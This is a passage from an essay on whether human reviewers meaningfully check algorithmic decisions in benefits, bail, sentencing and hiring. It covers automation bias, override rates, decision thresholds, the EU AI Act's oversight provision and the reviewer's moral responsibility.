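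An official may have the formal power to overrule a system but not feel free to do so. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. The caseworker has the final say, according to the public register of algorithms. But the paper points out that caseworkers may feel compelled to accept outputs they regard as objective, especially if they think the tool simply implements the law. The paper analyzes how this safeguard could fail but does not measure how often it does.

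Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. If 1% of the system's flags are wrong, the official sees on average 99 correct flags for every wrong one. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they cannot stay vigilant. The official also gets little practice at recognising wrong flags, and she can't learn from her mistakes if nobody tells her about them.

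### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time and information may not use them because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Green, following the psychological literature, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is following bad advice, as when the official stops a payment although the payslip on her desk contradicts the flag. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Reviewers who see only flagged cases mainly risk errors of commission, while a supervisor who monitors the whole system risks both.

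Laziness is only part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion with an AI label if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An agency could reduce the extra effort quite cheaply. If an official can confirm a flag with one click but must fill in a form to cancel it, the software is lowering *d*.

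The strength of the bias among professionals is less clear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without evidence of the bias had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. The review suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI properly. The set of studies is small, but it gives a reason not to apply results from online workers directly to a benefits office. Those results may still be relevant to officials under strict productivity targets, whose incentives are much like those of online workers.

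People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject correct advice because it comes from an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with people at West Point, the US Military Academy. The rates of automation bias were 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, at 45.1% and 44.4%. The gap between the two kinds of error may partly reflect how often the advice was right, since more correct advice means more chances to reject it wrongly. The experiment also tested only errors of commission. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption that reviewers mainly err by deferring too much to the system.

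Accusations may be a special case. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants used an AI's predictions to help them judge whether statements were truthful or deceptive. They wrongly rejected confident predictions that someone was lying. A flag for overpayment is also a kind of accusation. If officials react the same way, they will cancel some well-founded flags out of reluctance to accuse anyone, and *f* will be higher than their managers expect.

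### What earlier research found

Green's article did much to make scholars sceptical of human oversight. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and documents about risk assessment tools. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that people keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably carry out the oversight these policies describe.

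Some of his evidence comes from real use. London police who tested live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Judges in several US jurisdictions, however, regularly increased detention by overruling algorithms that recommended release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

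The police in Green's examples trusted their system too much, and the judges trusted theirs too little. Green acknowledges a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. The evidence from the judges is also less clear-cut than the evidence from the police, because a face match is either right or wrong, but a judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice may have made a worse prediction or may be less willing to take a risk.

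Green also argues that requiring human oversight can do harm if it gives people a false sense of security, because officials may then rely on a check that doesn't work and adopt a bad algorithm. He proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution, which would have to justify the algorithm publicly before using it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, a difference measured in standard deviations). When the AI outperformed the human, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but when the human outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

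In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most participants were doing something close to review. One set of experiments in the analysis is especially helpful because it used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 percentage points worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

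The average is not a reliable forecast for any particular office. The experiments varied enormously, and most took place on platforms that researchers had built themselves. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. Newer systems make fewer mistakes on many tasks, and the inequality implies that this makes it harder for a reviewer to help unless she improves too.

### What override rates reveal

Outside the laboratory, the most common statistic about reviewers is how often they overrule the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles using 24 pieces of data. The profile determined what help someone could apply for, and people in the third profile were offered little. Clerks could overrule the system, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics showing that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks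 lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and some feared trouble with supervisors if anyone later questioned an override.

In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend or become violent. About a hundred staff act as validators, who decide whether the tool's risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agree with the tool "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). This one official's estimate suggests an override rate of 5% or less.

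Such low override rates don't prove rubber-stamping, as the inequality shows, though critics tend to treat them as proof. The override rate is *d* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*), where the first term is the rate of correct overrides and the second is the rate of mistaken ones. A perfect reviewer of a system that errs in 1% of cases would override exactly 1% of its outputs. The reviewer in the worked example overrides about 2.4% of the same system's outputs, so she would look more diligent by override rate alone, even though she more than doubles the system's mistakes.

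In Poland, perfect reviewing is an unlikely explanation for how rarely clerks overruled the system. The Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 80% of local job centres wanted it changed. Clerks who thought this badly of it would presumably have overruled it more often if they had felt free to.

But even in Poland the statistic didn't capture everything clerks were doing. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why clerks who were critical of the algorithm rarely overruled it. They found that clerks faced pressure from policy and from their own organisations, and also worked around the system without openly correcting it. Clerks had some room to do this because they had to match a jobseeker's open answer about obstacles to work with one of 22 options.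 A clerk who picked the option that led to the profile she wanted would appear in the statistics as having accepted the computer's decision. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, likewise argues that researchers have focused on the limits of caseworkers' thinking and neglected the context in which they work.

The Catalan figure is ambiguous for a different reason. One outside researcher calculated from official data published in 2014 that 82% of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. Validators who agree with the tool 95% of the time may still be checking its ratings, because a medium or high risk rating may have been correct even if the prisoner did not reoffend, just as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain may be correct even if the day stays dry. Validators can check whether the tool's inputs are accurate and whether it has missed something important, but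 they can't know what the prisoner will do in three years.

Researchers sometimes use similar shortcuts. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI. By that measure, someone who reached the same conclusion independently counts as biased. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) handles the problem better. For some of its data, it estimates how many people would have disagreed with the AI on their own, using a control group that never saw the AI's recommendation. It then calculates what share of them the advice persuaded, separately for good and bad advice.

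A benefits agency could do much the same by having some officials decide a sample of claims without seeing the flags. It would also need to know which flags were wrong, and if the system is good, finding enough of them takes a lot of checking. If 1% of flags are wrong, an auditor who rechecks 500 will find about five errors, too few to estimate *d* with any precision. The agency could instead add flags it knows to be wrong to the officials' queues and count how many they cancel, provided it stops any they confirm from taking effect.

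### Can training and design improve review?

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence but reply that it mainly concerns badly organised review. They can argue that reviewers who get no new information, no time and no feedback will do badly, and that the remedy is to change those conditions.

The best evidence for this reply comes from child protection in the United States. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which teams of social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could consult or ignore a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of removal to foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with the score, although the teams investigated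 no more families overall.

The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that it drew their attention to things the algorithm did not cover, such as changes in a family's circumstances. The algorithm used past records of the family's history, while the workers also had the caller's current allegation. They discussed each case in a group of about five and knew what went into the score. These conditions closely match the list of what a reviewer needs, although the trial can't show which mattered most.

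The trial, however, compared social workers who had the algorithm with social workers who did not, so it shows directly that an algorithm can help people. The safeguard view depends on the reverse, that people improve on an algorithm. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide alone, so they estimated how it would have done. They conclude that workers with the tool probably did better than the tool would have alone, but this rests on more assumptions than the finding that injuries fell. An earlier user study of a tool for predicting reoffending, *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), has the same limitation. It found that algorithmic support made participants' predictions more accurate, with significant gains only among specially recruited participants.

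Professionals with knowledge of their own don't seem to defer automatically. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a score. They said their judgments differed from the scores because the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. They may have been right, or defending their first opinions.

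Other improvements have a weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding explanations or showing how confident the AI was made no significant difference on average. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues mention operators who caught automated errors, but describe the benefits of training and confidence scores as inconsistent.

Dividing the work differently may help more. *Beyond AI advice* argues that the person and the AI should judge each case independently before their answers are combined. The person can't be swayed by an output she hasn't seen. At the benefits agency, the official would assess a claim before learning that the system has flagged it, which takes longer than looking over a flag. If a formula then combined the two assessments, she would also lose the final say, which someone who holds the responsibility view would be unlikely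 to welcome. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better than people. Only three of their 106 experiments tried a fixed division of that kind, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

Suppose better conditions let the official correct 70% of wrong outputs and spoil only 1% of right ones. With the 5% system, she would leave 245 mistakes instead of 490. With the 1% system, she would still leave 129, which is more than the 100 the system makes alone. Investing in reviewers therefore helps most where the system is mediocre. With a very accurate system, the agency would probably also have to limit review to selected cases.

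### What the AI Act requires about automation bias

Lawmakers had at least part of this problem in mind when they required in Article 14 that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, as far as they know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 mentions no other cognitive bias, not even algorithm aversion.

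Laux and Ruschemeier think that adding a warning to the manual would not be enough for a provider to comply with Article 14. They argue that the article requires effective oversight, so the provider has to take measures that make automation bias less likely. Their reading fits the article's purpose but strains its wording, which concerns awareness of the bias. As they acknowledge, an agency that gives its officials fewer cases may reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

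The division of duties between provider and deployer adds to the difficulty. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer largely controls other contributors to automation bias, such as tiredness, workload and training. The Act mentions the bias only among the provider's duties, but Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible that deployers must address it too, because of their staffing duties under Article 26.

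Laux and Ruschemeier also warn about overcorrection. A provider who worries only about automation bias has a reason to design software that makes people suspicious of its outputs. If a prominent warning doubled the share of right outputs that the official wrongly overrides, from 2% to 4%, it would add 198 mistakes in 10,000 cases with the 1% system. Even if the warning also led her to catch every wrong output instead of 40% of them, it would remove only 60 mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted such mistakes to preserve human autonomy. If so, the provision partly reflects the responsibility view, although the claimants and the agency bear the consequences.

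The Act exempts certain systems from the high-risk category, and therefore from the provision, if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they are not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper review. Providers judge this themselves before they sell the system. But because of automation bias, a tool meant only to support a decision may end up effectively making it.

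Proving a breach would also be hard. One bad decision rarely shows that the official was biased, since she might have made the same mistake without the system. Experiments that re-create her working conditions are expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the records, including the time stamps. If the log shows that the official confirmed 300 flags at eight seconds each, an expert could testify that she can't have read the files. Laux and Ruschemeier would also like the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. Langer, Lazar and Baum write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are a simple way to check compliance but may not work, while experiments in many different settings take a lot of resources.

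All these tests require someone to know which outputs were wrong. That is straightforward when the system misreads a payslip. Langer, Baum and Schlicker also count unfair outputs as errors, and point out that detecting them requires choosing a standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss Langer, Baum and Schlicker's example of a system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for job interviews. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest, and the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The output is unfair by the provider's standard, but selecting one more woman would have made it fair, and a reviewer who considers the original selection fair has not necessarily missed an error.

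## Judging values and individual circumstances

A reviewer can also disagree with an accurate output. Suppose the benefits system correctly flags a claimant whose payslips prove that she was overpaid by 400 euros. But she has two children and will miss her rent if the agency stops this week's payment, and the agency could recover the money in instalments instead. An official who lets the payment go ahead has not corrected an error in the output, and an auditor who compared the official's decision with the payslips would count it as a mistake.

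### The threshold rule

Agencies rarely have proof this good. More often the system estimates a probability *p* that the agency has overpaid someone, and somebody has to decide how high *p* must be before the payment stops. Let *a* now stand for the cost of wrongly stopping a payment and *b* for the cost of missing an overpayment. If the agency stops the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *a*. If it keeps paying, the expected cost is *p* × *b*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which rearranges to

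*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful stoppage is nine times as bad as a missed overpayment, the threshold is 0.9.

If *p* is 0.7 for each of 100 claimants, stopping all their payments wrongs about 30 people, and continuing them misses about 70 overpayments. If the two errors are equally bad, the agency should stop the payments. If a wrongful stoppage is nine times as bad as a missed overpayment, the 30 wrongful stoppages count as much as 270 missed overpayments, so the agency should keep paying. Two officials can therefore agree on every fact about a claimant, including the value of *p*, and still disagree about whether to stop the payments.

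Checking for technical errors cannot settle their disagreement, because how much public money it is worth losing to prevent one family's arrears is a value judgement. An engineer can test whether about 70% of the claimants with a score of 0.7 received too much. A better system will produce more estimates close to 0 or 1, so that fewer claimants fall between 0.5 and 0.9 and the ratio matters less often. Research can also supply some of the facts behind the ratio, such as how many people fall into arrears after a stoppage.

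The rule also assumes that correct decisions do no harm, which is false for the mother in the example. Suppose that stopping a payment causes hardship *h* even when the agency did overpay. The threshold then rises to *a* / (*a* + *b* − *h*), and once *h* is as large as *b*, the agency should not stop the payment even if it is certain of the overpayment. Both *a* and *h* vary from person to person. A claimant with savings may manage for a month without benefits, while another with the same *p* loses her home.

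A decision-maker may also weigh errors by how they affect her. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) models US bail judges with a similar rule, in which errors matter to the judge only if they harm her reputation. These judges decide whether a defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. Everyone can see the mistake when they release someone without money bail who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when they jail someone who would have behaved well. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) gives the example of Keith White, who could not pay the 7,500 dollars bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A judge who worries mainly about visible mistakes will set the threshold for jail lower than the public might want. In a benefits office, the pressure could go either way, depending on whether managers hear more from auditors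 or from claimants.

### Choosing the values in advance

People can make these value judgements in advance, by setting the system's aims and thresholds, or case by case, by weighing what the system did not take into account.

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. Court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using twelve questions. A pending case added seven points, for instance, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and anything higher as high. Before the law, judges could hear the risk level but received no advice on how to use it.

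The cut-off of 14 was a bold choice, because about 90% of defendants scored below it, while judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The score would have been equally accurate with either cut-off, which is why Albright calls the choice "a normative decision". Such choices can also reduce releases. When US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their own tool, release rates fell by half, according to a study that Albright cites, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

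To choose a threshold well, people need to know how many cases will fall on each side of it and what will happen to those affected. They also need the authority to choose, which an engineer at the provider usually lacks. The law can help by specifying who decides and by making the choice public. A threshold would suit the democratic review that Green proposes for government algorithms, because it is a single number whose consequences can be counted.

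To judge case by case, the official needs some sense of which circumstances matter, as well as the time and independent information required to catch errors. *Better together* argues that deployers must give overseers knowledge of the context in which the system operates, such as the groups and places involved. The official also needs discretion to choose among lawful outcomes. If the statute requires the agency to stop every overpaid benefit at once, the claimant's need to pay rent is not a lawful reason to wait. If the statute lets her consider hardship, administrative law may limit how far the agency can hand that choice to a machine.

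If the legislature can foresee a kind of hardship, it can write an exception, and every claimant in that position will benefit. For example, an agency could suspend stoppages for anyone with an eviction notice. Case-by-case judgement matters most for circumstances that nobody foresaw or that are hard to put into a rule.

### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. He distinguishes individual justice from consistency and non-discrimination, which both involve comparing people.

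German lawyers call justice in the particular case *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that it is impossible to speak correctly in general terms about some things, including human behaviour.

A system that learns from past cases treats a new claimant as one of many people with similar records. More data makes that group smaller, but a probability of 0.7 still describes the group rather than her in particular. Doing her individual justice requires looking at her own circumstances. According to *On the Apparent Conflict*, the person in the loop may be able to do this by scrutinising information that the algorithm does not consider and by reasoning about mitigating circumstances in ways that it could not.

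One problem is that people generalise too. An official who believes a claimant's story about a confusing form relies on what she knows about other claimants and other forms. If individual justice rules out all generalising, no official can provide it. A more modest version, which requires the list of relevant considerations to stay open, seems easier to defend. Suppose the official learns that the claimant's former partner filled in the form and hid it from the claimant. The official can see that this is a reason for leniency even though no one had listed it as one.

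*Street–Level Algorithms* gives a reason machines have struggled here. An official who meets a strange case can rethink what the rule is for before she decides. A system that learns from past cases decides first and adjusts only after someone has corrected it, so it makes illogical decisions in new or extenuating circumstances.

That contrast has become less sharp. A language model can now read the claimant's letter and weigh the hardship she describes before the agency changes her payment, so the agency can't assume that only a person can consider context. Someone who still agrees with Binns that individual justice needs a human could say that it matters who weighs the hardship, but that requires a further argument about responsibility or dignity.

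### Empathy

A related reason for oversight, given in *Better together*, is that empathy brings in context. In one example, a teacher notices that a student keeps failing, talks to him, and learns that he has a learning disability or looks after his siblings. She can then extend his deadlines or assess him differently. In another, an employee misses deadlines after a bereavement. A sympathetic manager gives her some flexibility, while a system that scores performance on fixed metrics flags her for a penalty.

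In these examples, empathy prompts the teacher to ask about something the exam results don't show, and to give weight to the answer. Both depend on contact with the person. Even a kind official has little to empathise with if she sees only a tax record and a score.

Empathy is also a rather unreliable guide to fairness. An official may feel more for a claimant who writes well, or whose life resembles her own. The agency could get some of the benefit of empathy by requiring officials to ask every flagged claimant about rent, children and health. This would sound less warm, but it would reach people who are too ashamed or ill to volunteer the information.

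It also matters which cases the official sees. HIIG, a Berlin institute that researches the internet and society, found in a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. Cases with ambiguous facts are easy to pick out because their *p* is close to the threshold, but hardship cases are harder to find. The mother who owes 400 euros has a *p* close to 1, so officials would never see her file if the agency sent them only flags with *p* near the threshold.

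Even when officials do see such cases, they may focus only on the score. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that when people and machines decide together, attention can shift to the automated part of the decision at the expense of the moral issues. For example, two officials might spend their whole meeting on whether a score of 0.7 should have been 0.75 and never discuss the rent.

### Inconsistency and prejudice

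If one official applies a threshold of 0.5 and her colleague applies 0.9, a claimant with a *p* of 0.7 will lose her payment or keep it depending on which official handles her file. People are inconsistent even about plain facts. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* cites a finding that when pathologists judged the severity of the same biopsy twice, their two judgements correlated at only 0.63. Value judgements add more variation.

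A defender of discretion can reply that two cases may look alike on the screen and still differ. If one claimant has savings and the other would lose her home, an official who treats them differently is not being inconsistent. The agency can test this defence by giving the same complete file to several officials. If they reach different decisions, the claimant's circumstances can't explain the difference.

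Binns raises the harder problem that people may apply human judgement unevenly. If officials look into a claimant's circumstances only when she phones to complain, confident claimants get individual justice and everyone else is held to the threshold. The overall result would be unfair even if each decision were defensible by itself.

Prejudice can also affect human judgment. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* studied judges in Miami and Philadelphia, comparing the white and Black defendants they had narrowly decided to release. If judges applied the same threshold to everyone, these borderline defendants should have posed about the same risk. But the white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended, which suggests that judges accepted much more risk from white defendants than from Black ones.

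That is strong evidence against trusting unaided discretion, but replacing the judges with a threshold would not necessarily remove the prejudice. A system may have learned from records that prejudiced people created, and it applies what it learned to everybody. The agency can also guide discretion without abolishing it. According to *Better together*, the EU's Court of Justice has required member states to give officials who review automated matches of airline passengers "clear and precise rules". Such rules make decisions more consistent, but each one leaves officials less room to consider circumstances that the rules do not mention.

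### Judges and the young

Some of the best evidence on how reviewers use their discretion comes from sentencing in Virginia. In the early 2000s, the state began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares sentences before and after the change, using defendants ineligible for a score as a control group.

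Age counts heavily in the score because young people reoffend more often. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. The table shows how the scores affected young defendants relative to older ones, both in practice and in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation.

| Effect on young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had followed every recommendation |
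|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | up 4 percentage points | up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

Judges evidently used their discretion to treat young defendants more leniently. An assessment based only on predictive accuracy would count many of these overrides as errors. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges mispredict, because it assumed that judges were only trying to predict. The same caution applies to any study that counts a reviewer's departures from an accurate system as mistakes.

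Judges gave an alternative to jail or prison to fewer than half of the defendants for whom the tool recommended one. They were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence, but the study found no evidence of an increase statewide.

The scores also did not produce a robust fall in reoffending. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), estimates that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants. It describes the pattern of overrides as "suggestive of alternative objectives". That caution is appropriate because sentencing records can't show what a judge was thinking.

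Judges were systematically lenient towards the young, so Virginia could have left age out of the score or given young defendants a more generous cut-off instead of relying on overrides. The score would then have predicted reoffending less well, but it would have better matched the courts' idea of a just sentence, and a young defendant's sentence would have depended less on which judge heard the case.

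### Kentucky's judges and the recommendation

Kentucky provides an unusually clean test of what happens when someone other than the judge chooses the values. In June 2011, the state introduced a bail recommendation for defendants at low or moderate risk, but did not change how it scored defendants. Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%. High-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, saw no similar rise.

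Some of this rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. After accounting for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges, because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. This fits the data, but so does the explanation that judges accepted the legislature's view of how much risk the public should bear. A judge could quite properly do that.

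Either way, the judges kept a good deal of independence. Even after the law changed, they required money bail in roughly half the cases where it recommended none. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* looks at release from jail, which is a different outcome because some defendants can pay bail. It calculates that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but the rate rose by only 4. The report attributes the gap to the political pressures on judges who have to win and keep their posts.

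The judges' independence benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had fared about equally at low and moderate risk.

Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright took account of how each judge responded to the law, the gap shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants, often in different counties, followed the recommendation less. So a state can have a large racial gap even if individual judges mostly treat their own Black and white defendants alike. The racial gap no longer appears in the abstract of the 2025 version, so this finding is best treated as provisional.

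*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, concludes that their effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions is modest or nonexistent. The 15-point effect in Kentucky looks larger. One possible reason is that judges there received explicit advice backed by a statute, whereas a score alone leaves the value judgement to the judge.

### Recruiters and lenders

Reviewers in hiring and lending seem to use their discretion much less to correct a system's values. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice.

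The participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much when they used an AI as when they decided alone. The advice therefore did not replace these preferences, but the participants did not filter out the discrimination either. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

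HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers found something similar in a smaller decision. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally well qualified, so participants could have rejected a racially biased suggestion without settling for a weaker candidate. Their choices still mirrored the bias. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was, and people may behave differently with a real employer and real applicants.

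These results could occur even if recruiters care about fairness as much as judges do. A Virginia judge can see from the file that a defendant is 19 and knows why that might matter. A recruiter looking at one recommendation usually can't see that the system favours men, because this kind of discrimination shows up only across many decisions. An auditor with a thousand recommendations can find the pattern and have the system changed. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, changing the system reduced gender bias where review by professionals had not.

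Override rates are a poor measure of how well officials weigh individual circumstances, just as they are of how well officials catch errors. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) traced overrides by the officers who administer pretrial risk assessments to a mixture of personal, professional and organisational pressures. An official may override an assessment out of mercy, to avoid blame, or out of prejudice. Requiring a reason for each override should help an agency tell these motives apart, but only if the reason is informative. Kentucky required judges to give a reason, but they could satisfy the rule by saying "flight risk" over the phone, which didn't show whether the judge had learned something about the defendant or just didn't trust him.

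## When a reviewer can be morally responsible for the decision

A judge who says "flight risk" over the phone has attached a name to a decision, but the responsibility view requires more. On that view, the benefits official is there to be morally responsible for the decision. Whether she can be depends on her working conditions and on what people mean by "responsible".

Suppose the system mistakes a one-off back payment for monthly income, the official confirms the flag, and a claimant loses money he was entitled to. The official helped to cause the loss, because no payment stops without her approval. She may have had a duty to prevent it, and she may now owe the claimant an explanation and deserve blame.

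Any of these can be true without the others. A trainee who confirms the wrong flag because the screen froze has caused a stoppage but doesn't deserve blame. A manager may owe the claimant an explanation for something that happened while she was on holiday. An official who never opens a file neglects her duty even if every flag happens to be correct.

Deserving blame requires more than owing an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people often ask each other for reasons without accusing anyone, such as when they ask a friend why she turned down a job.

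### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that someone deserves blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. These requirements are known as the control condition and the epistemic condition (Kiener 2025). Ignorance does not excuse her if it is her own fault.

Control means more than causing something. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for whom control depends on whether the process behind a decision responds to reasons. Someone with severe agoraphobia lacks this control if she sees that a person in the street needs help but is unable to go out. Whether the official had it depends on what she would have done if the file had contained a payslip that disproved the flag.

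Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process behind a decision be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method, so they are responsible for the result. An official who decides to trust the system is responsible in much the same way, but one whose manager orders her to trust it may not be.

Suppose the official has half an hour for each flag, sees payslips as well as tax records, knows how the system tends to fail, and can cancel a flag without asking anyone. She meets both conditions. If she overlooks a payslip on her desk, she deserves some blame for the stoppage. If the employer issued a false payslip that would have fooled anyone, she isn't to blame, though she should still explain to the claimant what she relied on. She is also responsible for her value judgements, so a claimant whose payment she stops in the week the rent is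 due can fairly ask her why.

If she has the same training and powers but only four minutes for each flag, she can still cancel any of them, but she can't find out enough about the particular case. She may know that one flag in a hundred is wrong without being able to tell which. If she uses the four minutes sensibly, she isn't to blame for mistakes that only a phone call would have revealed. Nor should she cancel every flag she can't fully check, since nearly all of them are correct. But because she knows she can't check properly, she has a duty to tell her manager. If the manager keeps the four-minute target anyway, most of the blame for these mistakes moves to the manager, who knows about the problem and can act on it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that officials under such pressure may be responsible only on paper.

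Whether an official is to blame for signing decisions without checking them depends on why she does it. If she has the time and the files but doesn't read them, her ignorance is her own fault. Philosophers compare such cases to that of a drunk driver, who can't control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. If the agency gives her only a list of names and a button, she can't know anything about the cases, and she could be blamed at most for taking the job or keeping quiet about what it involves.

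In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, report that the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and warned its operator 0.2 seconds before the impact. That is roughly human reaction time, so the operator could do almost nothing by then. But the operator had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and someone watching the road might have braked. If the allegation is true, the operator is responsible for looking away, and Uber is responsible for relying on a person to stay alert with nothing to do.

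### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to owe an answer, although no one meets the conditions for being responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with the example of a candle. If someone burns down their house with one, we hold them responsible because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. With a machine, the manufacturer hands over control by explaining in an operating manual what the user should expect.

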